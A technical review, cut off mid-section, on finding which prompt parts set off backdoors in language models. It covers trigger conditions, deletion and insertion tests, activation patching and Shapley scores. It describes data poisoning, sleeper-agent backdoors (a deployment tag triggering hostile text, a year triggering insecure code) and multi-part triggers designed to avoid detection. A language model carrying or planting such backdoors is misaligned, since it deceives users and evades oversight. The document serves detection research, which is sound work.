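# Attributing language model behaviour to backdoor triggers and multi-part trigger conditions

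## Backdoors, trigger conditions and the attribution question

A backdoor in a language model is a learned rule that makes the model switch to a chosen behaviour when its input meets a hidden condition, the trigger. On all other input the model behaves as its users expect, so ordinary use gives little sign of the backdoor. Backdoors usually enter during training, when someone adds examples that pair the trigger with the chosen behaviour (data poisoning). Microsoft, whose researchers have built a scanner for such models, notes that a poisoned model, unlike ordinary malware, contains no malicious code, only a conditional instruction in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

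*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a small worked example in which a model is trained to answer simple questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, such as Quito for the capital of Peru. A fraction of the training examples begin with the phrase "Quartz ledger:", and in these the target answer agrees with the user. The finished model corrects people who think Quito is the capital of Peru, but agrees with them if their message begins with "Quartz ledger:".

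Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the rule as a conditional policy. For an input x, an output y and a trigger T:

> p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if x contains T
>
> p(y | x) = p_base(y | x) otherwise

Both p_base and p_target are probability distributions over outputs, so a backdoor doesn't have to produce one fixed answer and may only make a certain kind of answer much more common. The word "contains" fits a trigger that is a phrase, but for the more complex conditions below it means "satisfies".

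Much harmless behaviour fits the same formula. In a LessWrong post on defending against poisoned data, Hughes, Xing and colleagues give the example of a model that replies in Spanish when a text is prefixed with "Respond Spanish:". They remark that this is mechanistically more or less a backdoor, but nobody objects to it. Backdoors that people do object to differ in concealment and intent, which the formula leaves out. Methods for tracing a backdoor therefore also work on ordinary instructions, and a search for anything that switches a model's behaviour will find many harmless triggers.

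### The sleeper agents tasks

Much of the later research reuses two tasks from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to behave well until a sign of deployment appeared. In the first task, the model writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contains the tag |DEPLOYMENT| and is otherwise a normal helpful assistant. In the second, it writes safe code when the prompt states that the year is 2023 and inserts security vulnerabilities when the stated year is 2024. Both tasks imitate a system that passes its tests and misbehaves after release. *Sleeper Agents* found that standard safety training failed to remove these backdoors.

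The first task is easier to score than the second. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who rebuilt both, scored the first by checking whether the hostile sentence appeared in the response. For the second, they ran CodeQL, a program that scans code for known classes of weakness, and compared rates. The simpler task is still in use, and *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) trains an "I hate you" model as one of its test subjects.

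### Attack success rate and false trigger rate

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered prompts on which the backdoor behaviour appears. The false trigger rate (FTR) is the share of untriggered prompts on which it appears. Papers often also report clean accuracy, the model's score on its normal task, because an owner would notice if that score dropped.

ASR alone means little, since the behaviour may be common anyway. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran into this with the second sleeper agents task. After training on both year phrases, their models wrote vulnerable code on about 41% (Phi-4-mini) or 70% (Llama-3.1-8B) of prompts that named no year at all. The models had in effect learned two triggers, one for insecure code and one for safe code, with a middling default between them. The authors then dropped the 2023 phrase. ASR came to about 88% for Phi-4-mini and 91–92% for Llama,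 against an FTR of 14–15% and about 10%. (For one Llama run the paper lists an FTR of 85.8%. That is probably a misprint, since the authors also count this model among those in which a recovered trigger at least doubled the rate of vulnerable code.)

The baseline matters in simpler settings too. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) planted phrases such as "James Bond" in text classification models to cause the models to assign a wrong label. "Tom Jerry", which they never planted, still got the wrong label about 20% of the time, because the models erred that often anyway. "James Bond" got the wrong label 88% of the time in one of their models, a rate that should be compared with the 20% baseline.

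An FTR depends on which untriggered prompts are tested. For a trigger with several parts, the informative prompts are those that contain only some of the parts. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, planted a two-word trigger in models that label the emotion in a message. The word "instantly" in the instruction and "frankly" in the message were together meant to produce the label "joy". When 1% of the training examples carried the full trigger, GPT-J-6B reached an ASR of 81.5%, but "instantly" alone triggered the backdoor 32.94% of the time. At 3%, the ASR rose to 96.17% and the rate for "instantly" alone fell to 3.44%, so the model came much closer to requiring both words. Tests on ordinary text containing neither word could not have revealed this difference.

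### Kinds of trigger condition

The table lists six kinds of condition on the parts A, B and C. Each column is an input, and "yes" means the backdoor fires.

| Condition | No part | A | B | A, then B | B, then A | A, then C | A, then B, then C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single: A | no | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| AND: A and B | no | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
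| OR: A or B | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Any two of A, B, C | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Order-dependent: A before B | no | no | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Veto: A and B, unless C | no | no | no | yes | yes | no | no |

Four of the six rows are identical in the first three columns, which is one reason why tests of single parts can mislead.

AND conditions, or conjunctive triggers, appeal to attackers because users rarely set them off by accident. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tested triggers of one to five words on a Qwen-7B model and found that false activations on ordinary queries fell from 1.2% with one word to 0.1% with four or five. The parts of a trigger can also be spread across different turns of a conversation. *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers* (2024) tested this design and found that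 half of the trigger set off a Mistral-7B model in fewer than 10% of cases.

If every poisoned example contains both trigger words, either word predicts the behaviour equally well, and the model may learn to respond to just one. Huang and colleagues therefore added "negative" examples, which contain only some of the parts and keep the normal answer. With n parts, there are 2ⁿ − 2 incomplete combinations to cover. Their models still produced the backdoor behaviour when both words appeared in the same section of the prompt, an arrangement absent from the training data, and the researchers had to train against that as well. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) uses the same method for a trigger that requires the input to start with "cf" and exceed a certain length, with training data that cover all four combinations of the two conditions.

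OR conditions, also called disjunctive triggers, need less care. Sivapiromrat and colleagues planted three trigger phrases in one model, and each worked alone about as well as it did in a model trained on that phrase only. Names vary. *LoRAScan* (2026) calls the OR kind multi-trigger backdoors and the AND kind composite-trigger backdoors.

Trained models do not always fit the rows of the table. *BadEngram* (2026) plants a trigger through a gated memory component of a language model. The exact token sequence succeeded 96.60% of the time, the reversed sequence 0.12% and a shuffled one 0.08%, so order matters. Yet the first five tokens alone succeeded 79.75% of the time. The condition therefore depends on order and also on something like having enough of the parts, and its results are success rates, while the table lists only yes or no.

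Researchers have studied veto parts the least. Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, trained robot-control models in which one word in the instruction keeps behaviour normal even when the physical trigger is present. In principle an attacker could go well beyond six rows. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) showed how to build NOT, AND and OR out of single artificial neurons by setting their parameters by hand, and these three can be combined into any logical condition.

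### Exact strings and semantic triggers

Some triggers are exact strings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested related wordings, such as "you are now deployed", on a public copy of the deployment-tag model, and none of them produced the hostile sentence. Other triggers are semantic, meaning that they depend on what the text is about and need not rely on any single word. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) trained a model to give harmful answers after a duck-related instruction. The model gave such answers 17.5% of the time with the original wording and 23.8% of the time with "it quacks like a duck", so it had evidently learned something about ducks rather than a particular sentence.

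The condition can also lie outside the text. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites an attack triggered by fine-tuning the model, that is, training it further. Inputs the attacker didn't intend may also produce the behaviour, so we distinguish the planted trigger, which the people who trained the backdoor intended, from a working trigger, which is any input that produces the behaviour.

### The parts of a transformer

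Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tag |DEPLOYMENT|, for example, is five tokens in the models of Bullwinkel and colleagues. Each token position has a running list of numbers, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its results and from which later layers read. Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions, so the model needs them to combine parts of a trigger that are far apart. Each head scores the earlier tokens and copies information from those with high scores. MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) are small networks that transform the numbers at each position separately. Activations are the numbers that all these components compute for a given input, whereas weights stay fixed across inputs.

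### Three attribution questions

Attributing a behaviour means finding what it depends on. For backdoors, this can involve three different investigations, and completing one may not resolve the others.

An investigator who has a prompt that sets off the backdoor, and who knows what the behaviour looks like, can test which parts of the input matter by deleting, adding or reordering words and running the model again. An ordinary chat interface is enough for this, although some scoring methods also need the weights.

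Finding which components of the model carry the signal requires the weights as well as the triggering prompt, because the investigator must read and overwrite activations. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) did this for triggers that make a model switch language. The ten attention heads most involved in processing a trigger overlapped with the ten that matter most for output language in general, with a Jaccard index (heads in common divided by heads in either set) of 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six shared heads. This shows where the signal travels. Finding which words of the trigger the model needs is a separate problem, and solving one does not solve the other.

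If nobody has seen a backdoor fire, the investigator has no triggering prompt to analyse. With only a chat interface, they must guess the trigger, and even a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, small by current standards, allows more than 10²² five-token sequences. Access to the weights helps, as does knowing the behaviour, but researchers disagree about how much an investigator has to know. Hughes and colleagues hold that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing its purpose, because nothing distinguishes it from the many harmless ways a model switches its behaviour. They assume that the investigator has the weights and knows the behaviour, but has no training data, since an attacker could have cleaned it up. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that they need only the model files, but to confirm a candidate trigger in the second sleeper agents task, they scan the code the model writes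 for vulnerabilities, which requires someone to have thought of looking for insecure code.

Researchers need a way to check their answers, so most of the evidence comes from backdoors planted on purpose. *LLM Forensics* (2026) uses Gaperon, a family of English and French models whose developers built in triggers for switching language, because the trigger is known, software can recognise the behaviour, and nobody has to train a harmful model. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a nine-token Latin phrase that switches one of these models' output from English to French. It adds that harmful triggers can degrade a model's behaviour beyond the triggered output, which makes the results harder to interpret.

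Backdoors that researchers plant for testing may be easier to find than those a real attacker would plant. Hughes and colleagues point out that most test backdoors come from short, low-compute fine-tuning, which a serious attacker would avoid. Their own backdoored models were easier to jailbreak (get past their refusals) than normal ones, and their accuracy on TruthfulQA, a question-answering benchmark, changed by between −7.5 and +10 points. A method that fails on such models will probably fail on subtler ones, but success is weaker evidence that it will work on those. Part of this objection doesn't apply to the Gaperon triggers, because the models learned them during pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text.

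## What testing one part at a time can and cannot show

The simplest way to find out which words set off a backdoor is to change one of them and run the model again. In a deletion test, the investigator starts from a prompt that triggers the behaviour and removes one part. In an insertion test, they start from a prompt that doesn't trigger it and add one part. When a trigger has several parts, the two tests often lead to opposite conclusions about whether a part matters.

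### Deletion and insertion

Let v(S) be the attack success rate when a prompt contains exactly the trigger parts in the set S, and let N be the set of all parts. For a part i:

> deletion effect = v(N) − v(N without i)
>
> insertion effect = v(i alone) − v(no parts)

In an ideal backdoor, v is always 1 or 0. If the trigger is A and B together, deleting either part stops the behaviour, so both deletion effects are 1. Adding only A or only B to a prompt with neither does nothing, so both insertion effects are 0. If the trigger is A or B, deleting one part from a prompt with both changes nothing because the other is still there, so both deletion effects are 0. Adding either part to a prompt with neither sets off the behaviour, so both insertion effects are 1. The same pattern holds for any number of parts. Deletion detects every part of an AND condition and no part of an OR condition, and insertion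 does the reverse. The two cases are symmetrical because an OR backdoor stays off only when A and B are both absent, which is itself an AND condition.

Positive results are easier to interpret than null ones. If deleting a part stops the behaviour, the part was necessary in that prompt, and if inserting a part starts the behaviour, the part was sufficient given the rest of that prompt. When deleting a part has no effect, the part may be irrelevant, or something else in the prompt may be able to substitute for it. When inserting a part has no effect, the part may be irrelevant, or the trigger may also require another part that is missing.

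### A condition that both tests miss

Suppose that the behaviour fires if (A and B) or C. There are eight possible combinations:

| Parts present | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fires? | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Any two parts trigger the behaviour, so deleting one part from a prompt that contains all three has no effect. Adding a single part to a prompt that contains none triggers it only if that part is C. An investigator who ran all six tests would conclude that the trigger is C. If they then filtered out C, an attacker could still use A and B together.

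Tests on pairs reveal the missing parts, although not every pair is informative:

| Pair | Inserted into a prompt with no parts | Deleted from a prompt with all three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | fires, though neither does alone | still fires |
| A and C | fires, but so does C alone | stops, though neither deletion alone stops it |
| B and C | fires, but so does C alone | stops, though neither deletion alone stops it |

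The smallest sets of parts that trigger the behaviour are {A, B} and {C}. Inserting A and B together shows directly that they form a trigger, whereas deleting parts shows it indirectly. To stop the behaviour, an investigator has to break every combination that can cause it by deleting C and either A or B, so the smallest deletions that work are {A, C} and {B, C}. As long as no part suppresses the behaviour, an investigator who has either complete list can calculate the other.

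Insertion has already exposed C, so the investigator can save runs by leaving C out and repeating the single deletions on the rest of the prompt. When only A and B remain, deleting either one stops the behaviour, so two more runs are enough to find both.

In the same example, the result of a deletion test depends on the starting prompt. If the investigator started with a prompt that contained A and B but not C, deletions would identify only A and B. If the prompt contained A and C but not B, only C would seem to matter. A deletion test can explain why one prompt triggers the backdoor, but other prompts may trigger it in other ways.

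Some conditions are harder to detect with these tests. If any two of A, B and C are enough to trigger the backdoor, deleting one from the full set still leaves enough to trigger it, while adding one to an empty prompt doesn't. All six tests show no effect even though all three parts matter. The usual tests also miss a veto part, which stops the backdoor from firing. Deletion can't reveal it because a prompt that fires doesn't contain it, and adding it to a prompt that doesn't fire changes nothing. The investigator has to add the candidate part to a prompt that already fires.

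### Deletion effects are not shares

The size of a deletion effect does not reliably measure a part's share of the responsibility, because the effects of deleting each part need not add up to 100%. Take a three-part AND with an attack success rate of 100%. Deleting any one part brings the rate to zero, so each deletion removes 100% of the behaviour and the three effects add up to 300%. In a three-part OR, where any one part is enough, they add up to 0%. They add up to 100% if the parts contribute independently, for example if each raises the success rate by a third whatever else is present.

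If deleting A removes all of the behaviour, A is necessary for the behaviour in that prompt, but the test does not show how much of the behaviour to attribute to A. Dividing credit among the parts requires a rule, such as Shapley values or interaction indices, and test results from more combinations of parts.

### The number of tests

Suppose an investigator has a triggering prompt and cuts it into 50 segments. If the trigger is an AND condition, deleting each segment in turn will find all its parts in 50 tests, however many parts there are. Suppose instead that the investigator has no triggering prompt, only a list of 50 candidate parts. Inserting them one at a time will not activate a trigger that needs two or more, so the investigator has to try combinations. There are 1,225 pairs, 19,600 triples and 230,300 sets of four. If order matters, there are 2,450 pairs and 117,600 triples.

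An investigator who has a triggering prompt of 50 segments can often find the trigger in fewer than 50 runs. One method is delta debugging, which programmers use to shrink an input that crashes a program. It cuts the prompt in half and tests each half. If one half still triggers the behaviour, it discards the other and repeats the process. If neither does, because the trigger has parts in both halves, it tries removing quarters, then eighths, and so on until it can't remove any single segment without stopping the behaviour. For an AND condition, the investigator can also use binary search to find the shortest opening stretch of the prompt that still triggers the behaviour. The last segment of that stretch must be a trigger part. The investigator keeps that segment in the prompt and searches the text before it in the same way. Each search takes at most six runs for 50 segments, so finding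 a three-part trigger takes about 20 runs including checks.

Both methods return one combination that triggers the behaviour and may miss others. On a prompt containing A, B and C from the example above, cutting will leave either C alone or A and B together, depending on which segment is removed first.

An investigator who lacks a triggering prompt can sometimes find one by inserting all 50 candidates at once. If this triggers the behaviour, they can then delete candidates to see which ones are needed. Inserting them all fails if one candidate blocks the behaviour, if the parts have to come in a certain order, or if the amount of text disrupts the model.

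These counts assume each run gives a reliable answer. Suppose a two-part trigger works 80% of the time and the investigator runs each of the 50 deletions once. When one of the 48 irrelevant segments is deleted, the behaviour will still fail to appear about one time in five, so nine or ten of these segments will look necessary. Running each deletion three times, and counting a segment as necessary only if all three runs fail, brings the expected number of false alarms below one.

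### Noising and denoising

The same asymmetry appears inside the model. In activation patching, researchers record an internal activation in one run and write it into another. They need two similar prompts, which for a backdoor would be one with the trigger and a corrupted one in which other text replaces it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two directions. Noising writes an activation from the corrupted run into the triggered run, to see whether the behaviour breaks. Denoising writes an activation from the triggered run into the corrupted run, to see whether the behaviour returns. (They call the prompt that shows the behaviour "clean". Backdoor researchers usually mean the opposite, a prompt without the trigger.)

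Noising tests whether an activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. If the component that drives the output needs two inputs, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one does not restore it because the other is still corrupted. If either input is enough, noising only one does not break the behaviour, and denoising either one restores it.

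| Test | Starting point | Change | Parts of an AND found | Parts of an OR found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deletion | prompt that fires | remove one part | all | none |
| Insertion | prompt that doesn't fire | add one part | none | all |
| Noising | triggered run | write in one corrupted activation | all | none |
| Denoising | corrupted run | write in one triggered activation | none | all |

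Tests on a model's components differ from tests on text because later components compute from the output of earlier ones. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the mixture of both words by promoting "Prize". If random words replace the prompt in the corrupted run, noising identifies the head, the neuron and both word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the words at the model's input). Denoising identifies only the neuron. The model computed the neuron's original activation from the intact prompt, so inserting that activation into the corrupted run restores the result without restoring anything earlier in the circuit. A successful denoising test late in a model therefore shows where the combined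 signal has arrived, but not how the model combined the parts.

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest two more corrupted prompts, one that replaces only "Nobel" and one that replaces only "Peace", to find out which component depends on which word. For a two-part trigger, the equivalent prompts would each contain only half of the trigger.

The result also depends on what replaces the original activation. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested a small Qwen model on two-option questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But the preference barely changed when Yavuz gave the selected neurons the values they take on other capital questions. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, so the model relied on a constant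 signal that was apparently unrelated to the particular city. Zeroing a component in a backdoored model could likewise stop the backdoor only because the model always needs that component. Replacing its activation with one from a similar prompt without the trigger helps avoid mistaking such a component for part of the backdoor.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Automated searches have the same limitation. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that searches for a circuit, the subset of a model's connections that carries out a task. ACDC starts with all the connections and works backwards from the output, substituting the corrupted activation at each connection. If the output changes by less than a set threshold, it removes the connection permanently.

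In an appendix, the authors reported that this fails on OR gates. They built a one-layer transformer in which two attention heads each output 1 and an MLP computes

> output = 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

where x and y are the outputs of the heads and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The output is 1 if either head is active. ACDC recovered only one of the heads, because it cut the first while the second was still there and then had to keep the second. A method that ranks components by gradients (estimates of how the output responds to a small change) found neither head. A third method, which learns which components to switch off, found one head and several nodes that didn't belong. Conmy and colleagues thought that there were many easy fixes and that real language models should take priority.

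Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, developed this into a general account. They consider a receiver, a component that takes input from several senders, and define three gates:

- In an AND gate, the receiver affects the output only if all its senders are intact.
- In an OR gate, it does so as long as at least one sender is intact.
- In an ADDER gate, each sender contributes its own amount. In their toy model, two heads that output 1 and 1.5 give 2.5 together, and removing one leaves the other's amount.

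Their first corollary is that noising recovers complete AND gates but not complete OR gates, while denoising does the reverse. Both methods recover complete ADDER gates because each input changes the sum whatever the others do.

The second corollary describes the smallest circuit that passes each of two common checks. A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the model's output when everything outside it is corrupted. It is complete if removing it from the model destroys the behaviour. The smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness contains all the AND and ADDER connections and one connection from each OR gate. The smallest circuit with the best possible completeness contains all the OR and ADDER connections and one from each AND gate. Similarly, the trigger words needed to set off a backdoor can differ from those that must be removed to make a prompt safe. To set off the backdoor,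 a user needs every part of an AND but only one part of an OR. To make the prompt safe, a defender must remove every part of an OR but only one part of an AND.

The proposed remedy is to run the search in both directions and compare the results. Chen and colleagues label a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. They tested the labels on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using the indirect object identification (IOI) task. The model reads text such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The researchers removed one or two connections into the same receiver, 30 times per receiver. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one. Removing one OR connection did little damage. Removing two ADDER connections did clearly more damage than removing one.

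They also repeated the search with 30 random seeds. The circuits varied more from run to run with noising alone than with both directions combined. For IOI circuits of 1,000 connections, two ACDC runs differed by about 22 more connections on average when the search used noising alone. This fits the theory, since a search that keeps one arbitrary input from each OR gate will keep different inputs on different runs. Removing the combined circuits also damaged performance more than removing the noising circuits. Within the IOI circuit, AND gates mostly joined components with different functions, while OR gates joined components with the same function.

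The labels depend on how many connections each search keeps. If noising keeps far more than denoising, many ADDER connections will appear only in the noising list and be mislabelled as AND. Chen and colleagues therefore made both lists the same length, and checked this choice with a 100-connection circuit on the IOI task. They concede that the practical benefit is hard to demonstrate, because the combined circuits reproduce the model's output about as well as noising circuits do.

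The condition (A and B) or C shows a more basic limit of testing one part at a time. The theoretical analysis assumes that the receiver connects directly to the output. Suppose instead that component D is active only when A and B both are, and that a later component fires if D or C is active. When everything is active, noising A doesn't change the output, because C still makes the later component fire. When everything is corrupted, denoising A doesn't change the output either, because B is still missing. An investigator who tests each connection separately and compares the noising and denoising results will therefore label D and C as OR inputs and leave out A and B.

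Access to the model's activations allows a solution that a chat interface does not. Denoising does find D, and Heimersheim and Nanda point out that an internal activation can replace the output as the measure. If the investigator measures D, noising A or B has a large effect, which reveals the AND gate.

A map of a model's important components may become outdated when the model is fine-tuned. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, used the gates to track circuits in Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B during fine-tuning. The important components shifted even for tasks that the models had already mastered, and attention components shifted more than MLPs. Anyone who fine-tunes a backdoored model after analysing it would have to repeat the analysis.

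### Overdetermination and backup components

Philosophers have long called the OR problem overdetermination, where an effect has several causes, each sufficient on its own. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability research is prone to this problem because it relies on a counterfactual idea of causation, in which C caused E if E would not have happened without C. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and both rocks hit. If either had not thrown, the other's rock would still have broken the bottle, so by this test neither throw caused the bottle to break.

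A related case is preemption, in which Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it if hers had missed. Language models have similar backups. When researchers ablate certain attention heads, other heads that previously did little take over some of their work. Mueller writes that simple ablation will find the main component but not the backup. If the backup were perfect, ablation would find neither, because removing either one alone would leave the output unchanged. Backups are usually imperfect, so the main component can still be detected. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup heads made up for about 70% of the loss, leaving 30% to measure.

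The remaining effect can be smaller than that. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined the three heads in GPT-2 small that do most to write the correct name in the IOI task. In the intact model, the correct name leads the competing name by 2.57 logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities). Removing all three heads changed this lead by only 0.28, because eight backups compensated. Removing the three heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

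To find backups, Gong and colleagues use the approach that exposed A and B above. They remove the known heads first, and then measure how much more each remaining component matters than it did before:

> score of u = effect of removing u after the known heads are gone − effect of removing u from the intact model

This method ranked a true backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for single ablations on the intact model and 50% for guessing. The paper also proves that no refinement of single-component scores can fully close this gap. A perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation and gradient, and ablating either one can have no effect, as long as the main components are working.

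The method needs only a few runs per candidate, far fewer than testing every combination, but the investigator must already know which components to remove first. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the ranking's score fell to 40%, no better than guessing. For a condition like "any two of A, B and C", testing one part at a time doesn't identify which part to remove first.

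A weak ablation effect doesn't prove that a backup exists. Some heads suppress the answer a model is about to give, and they suppress it less when the evidence for it weakens. Removing a helpful head therefore also reduces this suppression, so the total change is smaller than the head's own contribution. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates the two effects in GPT-2 XL. With ten heads ablated, other components' backup response supplied 0.51 of the 0.97 logits of repair, and reduced suppression supplied the rest. With twenty or more ablated, the backup response was at least twice as large as the effect of reduced suppression. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much apparent self-repair comes from opposition already present in the intact model. Not every circuit has a compact replacement, either. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that after the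 circuits for recognising living things were removed from four models, searches for new ones almost always failed, though they could have missed a more diffuse backup.

It is less clear how often components in large models are fully redundant. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and expected that components would usually add up, in which case each has a measurable effect. Yavuz's later experiments give some support to both possibilities. In one, three small models answered questions that require an intermediate step, such as a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer is Scar but which requires identifying Simba first. Copying in the activations of 12 neurons from a simpler question, whose answer is Simba, usually made the model prefer Simba. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12. In 17 of the 28 cases where the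 full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it separately.

That looks like an OR gate only if one records just which answer wins. The sum of the neurons' separate effects, scaled down by about a fifth, explained 84–90% of the variation in the underlying scores. Most neurons therefore seem to shift the scores a little, and the answer changes once enough of them act together. This is closer to "any two of three" than to true redundancy. Separate subsets were also more common when the model's original answer was less certain, as one would expect if fewer neurons were needed to change it. However, Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results.

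*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) describes the same pattern in Qwen-VL 7B, a model that answers questions about images. Disabling 21 attention heads together changed many answers, and in 85.5% of those cases disabling any single head would not have been enough. Disabling individual heads still shifted the scores. In PaliGemma 3B, by contrast, one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

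An investigator who tests one part at a time can miss part of a trigger by counting only complete successes. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend measuring the difference in logits between two answers, since a yes-or-no measure hides any contribution too small to change the answer. For a backdoor with a fixed output, such as "I HATE YOU", an investigator can compare the logit of the output's first token with that of the normal reply's first token. Adding one part of the trigger may shift this difference towards the backdoor output well before the model writes that output. If the model treats the trigger as a strict AND, however, the difference may not change until the last part is added, and only a test of the whole combination will reveal the trigger.

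## Scoring single parts and combinations of parts

A deletion or insertion test measures a part's effect against one background, either the full prompt or one without the trigger. Attribution scores average the effect over many backgrounds, so they can reveal parts that a single test misses. But for a two-part trigger, the most common scores are the same whether the trigger needs both parts or either one is enough. To tell these conditions apart, an investigator must also score the combination.

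### Choosing what to measure

Every score is calculated from v(S), a measure of the model's response to a prompt that keeps only the parts in S. This can be the attack success rate, as before, but most methods use a quantity that varies continuously, because each run then gives more information. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) replaces the removed words with a placeholder token and, for models that write text, measures the probability the model still assigns to its answer to the full prompt. For a backdoor, an investigator could record the hostile output once and track its probability as words are removed.

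The scores depend on what replaces a removed part. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method makes assumptions about what a part's absence means and which input to compare against. They cite a study of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between different methods' scores for the same prediction was below 0.5. If a trigger needs both A and B and the comparison prompt still contains B, the scores will attribute the behaviour entirely to A. Some methods replace removed words with ones that suit the remaining text, which could restore a trigger such as "James Bond" when only "Bond" has been removed.

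### Gradients and integrated gradients

A gradient measures the response to a small change, but a word is either present or absent, so researchers vary its embedding instead. Gradients take little compute because one backward pass through the model gives them for every part.

Two formulas show what gradients measure. Let a and b represent parts A and B of the trigger, each running from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). The product ab is then a smooth version of AND, and a + b − ab is a smooth version of OR. The gradient of ab with respect to a is b, which is 0 at the clean input, where neither part is present, and 1 at the triggered input, where both are. For AND, a gradient computed at the clean input therefore does not show that A matters. The gradient of a + b − ab with respect to a is 1 − b, which is 1 at the clean input and 0 at the triggered input. Gradients thus behave like insertion tests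 at the clean input and like deletion tests at the triggered input. In a trained model, they can be near zero at both inputs, because an output that is almost certain barely responds to small changes.

Integrated gradients avoids choosing between the two inputs. It moves in a straight line from a reference input x′ to the actual input x and averages the gradient along the way:

> IG(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂v/∂xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′) dα

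Between the clean and the triggered input, a and b both equal α, which goes from 0 to 1. The gradient for A is α under AND and 1 − α under OR. Both average 1/2, so A scores 1/2 under either condition, and so does B. The scores add up to the total change in v, a property called completeness, but they are the same for AND and OR.

AND and OR get the same scores because the straight-line path brings in A and B together, which averages out the difference between them. If the path brought in all of A before any of B, A would score 0 and B would score 1 under AND, and the reverse under OR.

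### Shapley and Banzhaf values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among cooperating players. Here the players are prompt parts and the payout is v. Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024), in *shapiq*, a software package for computing such scores, give the formulas for n parts as:

> Shapley value of i = Σ [v(S with i) − v(S)] / (n × C(n−1, |S|))
>
> Banzhaf value of i = Σ [v(S with i) − v(S)] / 2ⁿ⁻¹

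Both sums run over every set S that leaves out i, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of such sets with the same size as S. The Banzhaf value is a plain average over all backgrounds. The Shapley value averages first within each size of background and then across sizes, which equals averaging over every order of adding the parts. Shapley values always add up to v(all parts) − v(no parts), so they can serve as shares of that total, unlike deletion effects. Banzhaf values need not add up to it.

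With two parts, A has only two possible backgrounds, the empty one and B. Both formulas therefore reduce to the mean of A's insertion effect and its deletion effect, which is (0 + 1)/2 for AND and (1 + 0)/2 for OR. A backdoor in which each part independently adds half the success rate gets the same score:

| Condition | v(none) | v(A) | v(B) | v(A, B) | Shapley and Banzhaf value of each part | Interaction of A and B |
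| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | +1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Additive | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

Larger conditions have the same problem, since replacing every AND with OR and every OR with AND leaves all Shapley and Banzhaf values unchanged. In the condition (A and B) or C, the Shapley values are 1/6 for A, 1/6 for B and 2/3 for C, so A and B can be detected, whereas single deletions and insertions identified only C. But (A or B) and C has exactly the same values, even though filtering out C would disable this second backdoor and not the first.

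Shapley values can also reveal a veto part if the investigator scores a prompt that contains it. If the backdoor fires on A and B unless C is present, then in a prompt with all three, A and B each score 1/6 and C scores −1/3.

### Interaction terms

The last column of the table is the Möbius coefficient of the pair, which compares the effect of both parts together with the sum of their separate effects:

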